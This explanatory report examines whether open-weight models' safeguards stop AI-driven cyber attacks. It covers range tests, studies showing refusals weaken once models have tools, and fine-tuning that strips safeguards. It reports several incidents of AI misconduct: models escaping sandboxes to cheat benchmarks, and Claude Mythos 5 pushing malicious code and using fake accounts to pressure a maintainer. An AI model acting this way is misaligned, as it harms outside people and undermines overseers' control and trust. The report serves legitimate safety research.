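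The conclusion is still an inference, because Baciu could not examine the attacker's machine and doesn't know which model was involved or whether it ran locally. A person may even have copied text back and forth between a chatbot and the school's network. Bitdefender sells protection against attacks like this one, but Baciu is open about which parts are interpretation.

A second incident involved closed models and no criminal. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment. According to CSIS, which relies on OpenAI's preliminary account, the models used a previously unknown flaw, moved between systems and broke into Hugging Face's live infrastructure, where they obtained answers that helped them cheat on the test. The incident shows that AI agents can compromise a real company's systems when nobody has planted a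 path for them to find, whereas success on a range only suggests that they can. It provides little evidence about open-weight models, because OpenAI was running these models itself, on its own infrastructure.

There are also signs of wider use by attackers. Balassone and colleagues cite a Google report on at least five malware families that use language models to write or disguise code during an attack. The same report describes the first documented case of attackers using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

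It is hard to tell from such cases how common AI attacks are. Hutchins warns that almost any attack involving AI makes the news, while ordinary phishing does not. Hutchins adds that the press spent weeks on PromptLock, supposedly the first AI-powered ransomware, before it turned out to be a university research project. AI attacks can also go uncounted, because an agent that uses standard tools and makes few mistakes may be mistaken for a human attacker. If the attacker in the school case ran a downloaded model on their own machine, no developer has records to check.

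## Did the models' safeguards stop them during the tests?

Safeguards did very little to stop the open-weight models in the government tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short exercise, while Kimi K3.1 Pro attacked three simulated networks without refusing anything. Yet in chat, Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses almost every direct request for help with an attack. The published results don't show what causes this difference.

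### What the testers recorded

In July 2026 AISI described its tests of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". The refusals it mentioned came from DeepSeek V4-Pro on narrow tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), and they hardly affected the testing. They probably came from the model's training, because AISI didn't run the open-weight models on their developers' servers, so filters on DeepSeek's service couldn't have caused them.

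UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 found that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" exploit development or offensive operations. This wording doesn't rule out occasional refusals, but it suggests that Kimi K3's weak exploit results came from a lack of skill rather than from refusals.

The finding on Kimi K3.1 Pro is more definite. According to Faisal, the model refused none of its range tasks, and AISI needed neither a jailbreak nor a modified copy. AISI used the released model through Moonshot's own service, and if Moonshot runs filters there, they didn't stop the attacks either.

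| Model | Tests | Safeguards during the tests | What the testers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | Narrow tasks | As released, on another company's servers | Occasional refusals, mainly in reverse engineering |
| Kimi K3 (open) | Exploit development, The Last Ones | As Moonshot provided it | Safeguards did not prevent attempts |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Doing Life, Doing Life Advanced, Zero Energy | As released, on Moonshot's service | No tasks refused |
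| Leading US models (closed) | Exploit development, The Last Ones | System-level safeguards disabled | Capability only |
| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | Doing Life, Doing Life Advanced, Zero Energy | Disabled | Capability only |

A count of refused tasks can miss cases where a model declines one action but carries on with another, or puts in less effort without saying so. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, so nothing suggests it held back much, though this can't be ruled out from the scores alone.

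### The same model in chat

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards in November 2026. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that its refusals were easy to bypass.

The 0.3 per cent covers all three subjects, so the rate for cyber attacks alone could be higher. If a third of the requests were about cyber attacks and all the compliant answers were to those requests, the cyber rate would be 0.9 per cent, which is still very low.

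Chance can't explain why the same model went ahead on the ranges. AISI made 32 attempts with it, ten on each of the two Doing Life ranges and 12 on Zero Energy. Repeated attempts at one range are nearly the same request, so it is safer to count the 32 attempts as three requests. Even then, a model that complied only 0.9 per cent of the time would accept all three less than once in a million tries.

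The difference in results must therefore come from the tests, but they differed in several ways, so it's unclear which one mattered. The people in FAR.AI's test asked openly for help with an attack. AISI gave the model a network, a goal and a set of tools, and let it work for up to 200 million tokens. FAR.AI's requests also covered chemistry and biology, which the ranges don't involve.

The two teams also measured different things. FAR.AI reported the share of answers that complied, whereas AISI reported refusals. A vague answer that neither refuses nor helps would keep FAR.AI's figure low but wouldn't necessarily count as a refusal on a range. So 0.3 per cent compliance doesn't have to mean 99.7 per cent refusal, although Struppek and his colleagues do write that the model "almost always says no".

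Models from developers other than Moonshot show a similar contrast. DeepSeek V4-Pro blocked every direct harmful chat request in FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, published in May 2026, but only occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop exploits, even though its chat safeguards seemed harder to jailbreak than those of other Chinese open-weight models. However, these comparisons are no better controlled than the one for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and having three of them doesn't make up for the lack of controls.

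### Why the models may have gone ahead

Refusals learned in chat may not carry over when the model has tools. Developers may teach a model to refuse mostly through conversations in which someone asks for something harmful. In a simulated attack, the model chooses actions over hundreds of rounds, and many of those actions look ordinary on their own. This would explain all three contrasts, but the government tests can't confirm it because they didn't include matching chat requests, as controlled studies of refusal transfer do.

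The model may also have complied because the task resembled an authorised exercise. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their networks, and a tester's brief looks much like a range task, with a defined network, a final goal and standard security tools. A model that carries out such a brief but refuses an open request for help with a crime could be behaving as its developer intended. The lack of refusals would then be due to how the task looked, and the model might have complied just as readily if someone had described the same job in chat.

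A model has no reliable way to check who owns a network, and an attacker can give it a brief that looks the same as a penetration tester's. If a model will carry out an attack because it appears authorised, its refusals mainly stop people who say they are doing something illegal, and they would do little to protect a company from other attackers.

A third possibility is that Kimi K3.1 Pro recognised that the network was simulated and concluded that nobody could get hurt. There is some evidence that its predecessor, Kimi K3, could tell when it was being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recalls that Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model, to find a benchmark's answers online. It probably had to work out that it was taking a benchmark before it could look for the answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is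 a further-trained version of Kimi K3 and may well have kept that ability.

Recognising a test isn't enough to explain the results. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly all of a series of blunt requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, which must also look a lot like a test. The model would have to treat the two kinds of test differently, perhaps because it's plainly meant to refuse the blunt requests but attack the network. Simulated networks don't make every model comply, either. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 attempts on Fudan's simulated networks, though its developer's filters may have caused some of those refusals.

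Some evaluators tell the model that its environment is simulated, so it may not have to infer this. Anthropic describes four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that an outside partner built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the environment to the open internet. A model that attacks because it treats its targets as simulated can do damage if they are real.

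Only one of these explanations, that the models recognized the simulation, gives a reason to expect more refusals in a real attack than in a simulated one. A real target has employees, customers and years of accumulated files, so a model that went ahead only because nothing seemed real might stop. But an attacker could lie to the model about the target, and anyone with the weights could train the refusals away.

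Finally, Moonshot may have meant the model to accept this kind of work. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company argued that open weights let more organisations find and fix flaws in their own programs, even neglected old ones. Moonshot was defending publishing weights in general, not explaining which requests its model should refuse. But a developer that wants its model to help defenders has a reason not to train it to refuse every security task.

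The developer may have been permissive, and the task may have looked authorised. Together, these explanations can account for both the chat result and the range result without assuming a fault in the model's training, so they are at least as plausible as a failure of refusals to carry over from chat to the range. They also fit the low refusal rate on AISI's narrow tasks, which resemble the exercises people use to learn computer security. It is less clear why V4-Pro's refusals were mainly on reverse-engineering tasks. Requests to take a program apart may resemble requests to break its copy protection, which a developer might have trained the model to decline.

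### Why security requests are hard to sort

AISI calls cyber a "dual-use" domain, meaning that the same knowledge serves both attack and defence. Suppose a hospital's IT department finds a server that nobody has updated for years. An employee asks a model whether someone could use a known flaw to take control of the server, because the hospital needs to know whether it must replace it this week or can wait until next year. A criminal who has broken into the hospital's network could ask the same question in the same words in order to take over the server.

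Refusing to help with attacks can block legitimate security work, because many defensive tasks involve attacking something. Testers break into a company's systems to show which weaknesses matter, and analysts take malware apart to learn how to remove it. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who ask for such help are entitled to it. A model that refuses them all turns away 95 defenders to stop five attackers, who may be able to use a different model. Refusing could still be the better choice, because one successful attack on a hospital could do more harm than 95 refusals.

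The problem is probably smaller for chemical and biological weapons, because far fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed help making them. A developer can train a model to refuse such requests fairly broadly without losing many customers, but broad refusals in computer security would prevent many professionals from using the model for legitimate work.

Developers of closed-weight models can partly avoid setting one refusal policy for everyone by treating users differently, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. Once a model's weights are public, everyone has the same copy with the same trained refusals, so a hospital employee and a criminal who make the same request get the same answer. The developer has to choose one refusal policy for all users or make the model less capable for everyone, as Moonshot tried to do by removing security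 data from the training data.

Moonshot's argument about defenders is stronger for finding flaws than for running whole attacks. A small organisation with nobody to review its old software could gain a lot from a model that finds the flaws in it. Fewer organisations need a model that can run an attack on its own, from an outside connection to the final goal. Penetration testers carry out such attacks, but they normally agree with the client beforehand on what they may test, and a model running on somebody's own computer has no such agreement to check.

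### Why range scores don't rank safeguards

The main comparisons are between open-weight models as released and closed models with their safeguards switched off. Anthropic says it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that ship with a model.

Testing a model with its protections off makes sense for measuring capability, but the scores are then almost useless for comparing safeguards. Mythos 5 completed the Doing Life range twice in ten attempts with its protections off. The public version has them on, so an ordinary customer might have got much less far. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the same range three times in the version Moonshot's customers get. The two models' close scores are therefore not evidence that their safeguards are about equally weak.

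It also doesn't follow that Mythos 5's safeguards would have worked. A jailbreak might have bypassed them, or a filter might have allowed an attack that looked like a legitimate penetration test. Measuring whether they work requires a run with the safeguards on.

A model may still refuse tasks after its system-level safeguards are switched off, because refusal training is stored in the weights. Such refusals can make the capability score too low, both for a closed model tested without its filters and for an open-weight model run as released. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse, so its score is easier to interpret. If it had refused half of its ten attempts at Doing Life, its three completions would have come from only five real attempts, and the comparison with Mythos 5 would have looked quite different.

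### What a fair test would hold constant

To find out whether a model's refusals in chat carry over when it can use tools, testers would have to give it the same harmful goal in chat and as an agent. They would have to keep everything else the same, including the model version, host, filters, reasoning settings and wording of the request. The request would also have to imply the same things about who owns the target, whether the owner has agreed and whether the network is real. Testers would also need one definition of refusal that covers a flat no, a vague answer and an agent that stops halfway.

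Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested the model in two configurations that differed in several of these conditions at once. The first ran on Moonshot's servers with reasoning on and the provider's filter active. The second ran on another company's servers with reasoning off and no such filter. Comparing them shows how much the model's behaviour can vary between realistic set-ups, but a difference in refusals could come from the host, the reasoning or the filter. To measure the filter's effect, testers would have to switch it on and off while keeping everything else the same. Agarwal also ran three other models under the same protocol in the same period, which helps to separate behaviour specific to Kimi K3 from effects the test would have on any model.

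After the basic comparison, testers could vary the other conditions one at a time. If the model stops refusing the same request as soon as it gets tools, its refusals don't carry over from chat to agent use. If it also stops refusing in chat once the owner appears to have agreed, it is responding to apparent authorisation. Presenting the network as real, while keeping it isolated, would show whether belief in a simulation matters. The developer's intentions are harder to test this way, and the simplest solution would be for Moonshot to publish which security tasks it wants the model to accept.

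To measure how often a model refuses, the testers would need many different tasks, because more attempts at the same three ranges mostly repeat the same three requests. If a model refused none of 100 unrelated tasks, its true refusal rate on tasks of that kind would probably be below 4 per cent. Most of the tasks could be much shorter than a full range, since a model doesn't have to finish an attack to show whether it will start one. A few long runs would still be needed to catch a model that starts an attack and refuses later.

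The set should also include harmless security tasks, such as explaining an antivirus warning, because a model that refuses everything would look very safe on the harmful tasks alone but be useless to the hospital employee. To also compare open and closed models, testers would have to run each model with the protections its ordinary users get.

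## Why might a model refuse in chat and still act as an agent?

Several research groups have found that models generally refuse harmful requests less often when they have tools than when they can only chat. A likely reason is that developers teach refusal mainly through written answers, and this training only partly carries over to a model's choice of actions. But the controlled studies mostly used small models and short tasks, so they can't show how much this explains why Kimi K3.1 Pro attacked AISI's ranges without refusing.

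### An early comparison

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks for agents in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger and order a fake passport by email. Every task also has a harmless version, which in this case is reporting a lost passport to a consulate. Models almost never refused the harmless versions, so when they refused a malicious task, it wasn't simply because the task involved using tools.

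Refusal rates varied widely, even among open-weight models. Mistral Large 2 refused 1 per cent of the harmful tasks, while the smallest Llama 3.1 model refused 94 per cent.

The researchers also wrote a set of similar requests that a model could answer in a single chat message. GPT-4o refused 50 per cent of the agent tasks and 73 per cent of the chat requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 89 per cent of the agent tasks and 95 per cent of the chat requests. Two older Claude models also refused more often in chat.

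For the Claude models, this evidence is thin. The paper reports comparing 76 tasks, but its percentages only fit a sample of 44 or a multiple of 44. If there were 44 tasks, each Claude model refused three more requests in chat than as an agent, and GPT-4o refused ten more. The chat requests were similar but not identical to the agent tasks, and the agents' standard instructions were to call all necessary tools, which may have discouraged refusals. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggested that refusal training may have focused on chat and sometimes fails to transfer to agent tasks, and later studies tested this more carefully.

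### Refusing and acting in the same run

A model can refuse a request in writing and carry it out in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models for this, three of them open-weight (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7). Each model was given simulated tools from one of six fields, such as finance, law or running computer systems, and asked to do something it was not allowed to do. Most of the requests included a jailbreak. A program checked whether the model attempted a forbidden tool call and, separately, whether its final answer was a refusal that gave away no personal data.

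With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80 per cent of runs, while the other five models did so in 21 to 33 per cent. Claude led mostly because it used tools less, calling none in 74 per cent of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time.

When a model made a forbidden call, it usually didn't refuse in writing. But even when the instructions included an explicit safety reminder, models did both in 219 runs, roughly 5 per cent of the runs with that reminder, and every model did so at least once. GPT-5.2 did it most. With instructions that encouraged tool use, it refused in writing in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79 per cent.

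Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound because of the order of events. The researchers scored the answer a model gave after its last tool call, so the model may have fetched some records, seen that they were confidential and then refused to pass them on. A late refusal still helps if the only harm is that the user sees the data, but it would be little use in a network attack, where the agent may already have changed an account or shut down a server.

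The open-weight models did especially badly at running computer systems, the field closest to computer security, where forbidden actions included reading stored passwords. With ordinary instructions, GLM-4.7 avoided forbidden calls in 11 per cent of runs, Kimi K2.5 in 7 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2 in 5 per cent. DeepSeek's figure may be slightly unfair, because the model also triggered the rules in 14 per cent of runs with legitimate requests, far more often than the others.

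Every run in this study included tools, so the study can't show whether a model would have refused the same request in chat. Later papers sometimes incorrectly describe it as a comparison of the same requests with and without tools.

### Matched requests with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts in sets of three, covering finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set expresses the same intent in plain chat, with tools and ordinary wording, and with tools and wording that pressures the model. The intent is harmful in 384 sets and harmless in the other 384.

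Each field has five tools, such as one that changes a student's grade and one that retrieves a patient's record. For each of the 20 tools, the researchers defined a forbidden action that a program can detect, such as a call that requests protected data or leaves out a required approval. The program flagged harmless requests in at most 3.4 per cent of runs for any model.

The researchers tested five open-weight models with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their main measure is *conditioned divergence*, the share of requests refused in chat whose tool-enabled twin produced an unsafe call:

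conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) ÷ (all requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it received the same 289 requests with tools and ordinary wording, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of them. Its conditioned divergence is therefore 150 ÷ 289, or 52 per cent.

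The measure leaves out requests that the model accepted in chat, so a model can't get a high score just because it rarely refuses. But the measure also doesn't show whether a model is less likely to make unsafe tool calls on requests it refuses in chat. We can work this out from the published rates. Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls on about 209 of the 384 requests, including about 59 of the 95 it had not refused in chat. That is 62 per cent of those 95, not much higher than the 52 per cent for refused requests.

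The table gives the same calculation for all five models. The last two columns show how conditioned divergence changed when the model's instructions included a safety reminder. All figures are for ordinary wording.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call when it had not refused in chat (calculated) | After a chat refusal, neutral instructions | After a chat refusal, safety reminder |
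|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% | 8% | 4% |

Chat refusals give some information about how a model will act as an agent, because every model made fewer unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat. Llama-3.1-70B made unsafe calls half as often on those requests. But comparing models by their chat refusal rates would be misleading. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often, yet Qwen3-14B's conditioned divergence was more than twice as high.

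Command R looks safe in this test partly because it uses tools less often in general. It used them on just 40 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. It called a tool on only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so a low figure doesn't always mean that a model chose its actions carefully.

Safety reminders reduced conditioned divergence in all five models, by a lot in Gemma and hardly at all in Mistral. The comparison is a little rough because the reminder was also added to the chat version, so the results with and without it may cover different sets of refused requests. For open-weight models, a reminder offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because whoever runs the model writes its instructions. It could still help a company that wants its own agent to act safely.

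Most of the divergence was already present with ordinary wording. Wording that put pressure on the models raised conditioned divergence from 52 to 66 per cent in Qwen and from 29 to 35 per cent in Mistral, but did not raise it in the other three.

The study's main weakness is that the tool-enabled prompts don't just add tools to the chat prompts but also name specific tools to use. Some of the unsafe calls may therefore result from the new wording. Even in chat, rewording a request can change the answer, so it would be useful to know how much the answers diverge between two chat versions of the same request.

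### Is it enough for the tools to be there?

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated some of these changes. They gave eight open-weight models the harmful AgentHarm tasks, keeping the text of each task the same while changing the instructions around it in four stages. The models first received the task in ordinary chat, then with instructions to behave as an agent but no tools. In the third stage, the models could see the tools but had to reply in words. In the fourth, the researchers told them to use the tools.

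| Model | Refused in ordinary chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
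| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |

Agent instructions alone had no consistent effect, and several models refused slightly more often. But refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, even though the models were supposed to answer in words. This stage accounts for 23 to 62 per cent of the total fall, depending on the model. Telling the models to use the tools lowered refusals further, most of all in Qwen3-32B, from 81 per cent to about 30. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest fall overall, from 94 per cent in chat to about 10.

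Seven of the eight models refused between 89 and 100 per cent of the tasks in chat, but the same seven refused between 10 and 79 per cent when instructed to use the tools. A buyer comparing Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B by their chat refusals would see no real difference, although one refused eight times as many tasks as the other when it could act.

The stages with and without tools still use different scoring methods. When the model had no tools, another AI model judged whether its written answer complied; when it had them, a program looked for calls to the tools that the harmful task required. Rodríguez and colleagues accept that this difference, along with the changes in wording, may explain part of the gap. The scoring difference probably can't explain all of it, because refusals also fell sharply between the two stages with tools, which were scored the same way.

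### What happens inside the model

The usual explanation is that safety training gives a model much less practice at declining a tool call than at refusing in writing. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that writing an answer and choosing a tool are partly separate processes inside the model, and that safety training mostly affects the writing. They call this a hypothesis because their experiments only recorded what the models did.

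Gupta and colleagues looked for evidence in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for harmful and harmless chat requests separately, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a mathematical direction along which the two kinds of request differ. They used how far a new request's activations lie along this direction as a measure of the model's internal refusal signal.

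In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when the request came with tools. In all five, it also tended to be weaker for requests that led to an unsafe call. If you picked one such request and one that didn't lead to an unsafe call at random, the first would have the weaker signal 76 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Llama-3.1-70B was the exception. Its signal did not measurably weaken with tools, yet it made unsafe calls on 23 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat. There must be another cause, at least in that model, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weaker signal generally explains only part of the gap. Their measure also can't separate the effect of having tools from that of the different wording.

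The signal may reflect how harmful a request seems to the model more than whether the model is about to refuse, because the researchers derived it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. If so, a weaker signal would suggest that tools make harmful requests seem less harmful to the model.

The results of Rodríguez and colleagues are evidence against that reading. In their eight models, the activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well when tools were present, even along a direction computed from chat alone. They also compared chat and tool versions of requests with equally strong harm signals. The models refused in chat almost regardless of the signal's strength, but with tools they mostly refused only when it passed a much higher threshold. For the third of harmful requests with the weakest signals, refusal rates were between 43 and 98 percentage points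 lower with tools than in chat.

Adding tools shifted the activations along the harm direction, but about as much as it shifted them along random directions. So this shift doesn't by itself prove that tools specifically weaken the model's ability to detect harm. The model may instead detect harm about as well as before but need more of it before it refuses.

If this is right, giving a model tools should weaken its refusals most for requests that look only moderately harmful. That could matter a great deal for hacking, where many requests look like ordinary administration or authorised testing. As an agent, a model might still refuse a task with an openly criminal purpose, but accept a suspicious one that it would have refused in chat.

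Neither study can establish what caused the higher threshold. It could result from too little safety training with tools, as Cartagena and Teixeira suspect. Training in tool use could also contribute, if it mostly rewards a model for finishing the job. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model after each stage of its training, and outsiders can do that only if the developer publishes those intermediate versions.

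### Text training can sometimes carry over

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that teaching a model to refuse in writing sometimes changes its actions considerably, so written refusals and tool calls are not completely separate.

In one test, seven open-weight models had a single tool, which fetched web pages. Each request included a page's address. When asked to summarise the page, a harmless task, the models fetched it 95 to 100 per cent of the time. When asked to use the same page for something harmful, six of the seven fetched it 44 to 90 per cent of the time, and Mistral-7B fetched it 8 per cent of the time. All seven fetched the page less often when the request was harmful, so access to a tool doesn't remove a model's caution altogether.

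In about a third of the cases where a model fetched the page for a harmful request, it also refused the request in writing in the same turn.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. None of the examples involved tools. Afterwards, three models fetched pages for harmful requests less often, with the rate falling by about 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. All three still fetched the page for at least 95 per cent of the harmless requests, so the training hadn't just made them use the tool less in general.

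The other four models gave no clean result. Llama-3.2-3B fetched fewer pages for both harmful and harmless requests. Two others stopped using the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B started repeating fragments of tool calls. The researchers call the experiment a pilot, and they trained each model only once, with the same settings for all. Different settings might have worked better for the four failures, or worse for the three successes.

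Refusing in chat and refusing as an agent seem to be connected in some models, but too loosely for a developer to rely on. The successes suggest that the gap between them isn't a fixed property of language models. If 80 written refusals can shift a small model's tool use this much, training on refused tool calls might shift it further, though Nawal and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

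Fetching a page is also a mild action, because the tool can only read and the model can still refuse to help afterwards. On average, about a quarter of the answers after a fetch were harmless. Mistral-7B rarely used the tool but often gave harmful answers without fetching a page, so a test that counted only tool calls would have made it look like the safest of the seven models.

The researchers also changed parts of the harmful requests to see what the models reacted to. Replacing the requested action with something neutral, such as "describe", changed the rate of tool use by 19 points on average, while replacing the harmful topic changed it by only 8. Reacting more to the action than to the topic is sensible, because a question about malware may be legitimate. But an attacker can break a harmful job into actions that each sound neutral, and an agent does much the same when it works through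 a long task one step at a time.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

The controlled studies used simulated tools and mostly small models. A security incident at AISI involved real people and one of the strongest closed-weight models of its time.

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. AISI had used several models as agents in 122 runs of a capture-the-flag challenge. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters.

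Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten runs came from Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in total. The remaining run was one of 79 by other models. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

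In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. As far as AISI knows, nobody was harmed. The agents had no specific instruction to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people, and AISI thinks they may have tried unusual methods because the challenge was nearly impossible.

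At first AISI couldn't tell whether the agent had understood that its actions were real. A team there then recreated the situation in a simulation and ran it again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

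These findings weaken the hopeful view that models attack simulated networks in range tests only because they know nobody can get hurt. The targets in the incident were real, and Mythos 5 had no good reason to treat them as simulated. A model that concludes without good reason that its targets are simulated could do the same during a real attack.

In some cases, Mythos 5 answered that real people would be harmed. Belief in a simulation explains these cases even less well, although the model may not have considered this question while working. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a test.

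Cartagena and Teixeira saw a milder version of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one run, the model identified the request as a jailbreak and reasoned that it should not help bypass security. It then tried to read four stored passwords anyway, reasoning that the system's own access controls would stop anything improper. By a rough keyword count, Claude noticed a risk and then went ahead in most of its unsafe runs. Asking a model to think before it acts may therefore help less than hoped, because the model can also use its reasoning to justify an unsafe action.

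The incident differs from the refusal studies because nobody asked Mythos 5 to attack the software project, so it had no harmful request to refuse. The model chose the attack itself as a means to an end. The replay compares the model's actions with its answers to a question about harm, which is related to refusal transfer but not the same. It is still the only evidence here from a long computer security task, and it suggests that the gap between what a model says and does isn't limited to small models making a single call.

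### What hasn't been tested

The controlled comparisons cover models much smaller than the ones that can complete a range. The largest model in the studies by Gupta and colleagues and Rodríguez and colleagues has 70 billion parameters, and those tested by Nawal and colleagues have at most 12 billion. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion. Size alone didn't predict the gap among the small models, so there is no simple trend to extrapolate to larger ones. Rodríguez and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, whereas an agent on a range normally reasons at length before it acts.

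The tasks were also short. Gupta and colleagues scored the call a model proposed without carrying it out, and Nawal and colleagues looked at the decision to fetch one page. Cartagena and Teixeira allowed up to ten rounds, while an attack on a range can take hundreds. Over a long attack, a model might start refusing as evidence of harm builds up, or it might become less likely to refuse because each new step adds little to what it has already done. These experiments can't show which is more common.

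Evidence on hacking is especially limited. Gupta and colleagues, whose study has the most complete set of matched prompts, included no cyber tasks. AgentHarm has a cybercrime category, and Rodríguez and colleagues used its tasks, but both studies combined all their categories when they compared chat with tool use. The published averages therefore don't show whether a model's gap between the two settings is larger or smaller for hacking than for, say, fraud.

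Cyber tasks are also harder to score this way. A program can flag a request for protected hospital records that lacks an approval, but a network login with an administrator's password could be part of an attack or an authorised test. A list of forbidden actions like the one for grades and patient records therefore wouldn't be enough.

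## Can protection be built into weights that anyone can download?

So far, nobody has built protection into open weights that a skilled user can't remove. Developers can make removal harder, and in biology this has worked fairly well. Moonshot tried to withhold some computer-security ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the released model still solved about four-fifths of the company's own exploit tasks.

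### Why refusals don't last

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, with unlimited attempts on a private machine. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a version of the company's own gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also bring out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released, so a company that adapts a model to its own work may weaken the safeguards by accident.

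Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this burdensome. That would still help, because many would-be attackers have little money or don't know how to fine-tune a model. But only one skilled person has to do the fine-tuning, since they can publish the modified copy for everyone else.

### Withholding the knowledge

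The main alternative is to filter dangerous material out of the data used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. To reverse the filtering, an attacker has to teach the model the missing material.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering biological material out of pretraining data made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best methods applied after pretraining did. The paper also estimates that collecting good material to teach a model the missing biology could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) still ranks strict pretraining filters as the most durable safeguard so far, although it calls the protection of open weights an unsolved problem. In its own experiments, removing viral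 proteins from the training data made models worse specifically at tasks about viruses, and the effect was larger in bigger models.

Removing only some of the training data on a subject may achieve little. OpenAI reduced the amount of biology data in gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as they would have expected without the reduction. Casper and colleagues, five of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, think filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science. It seems to work less well for niche topics, or for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests.

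Hacking is a difficult case because it overlaps heavily with programming. A developer can leave most of virology out of a coding model without making it worse at coding. But finding a security flaw and fixing an ordinary bug both require reading code closely and understanding how it can go wrong.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

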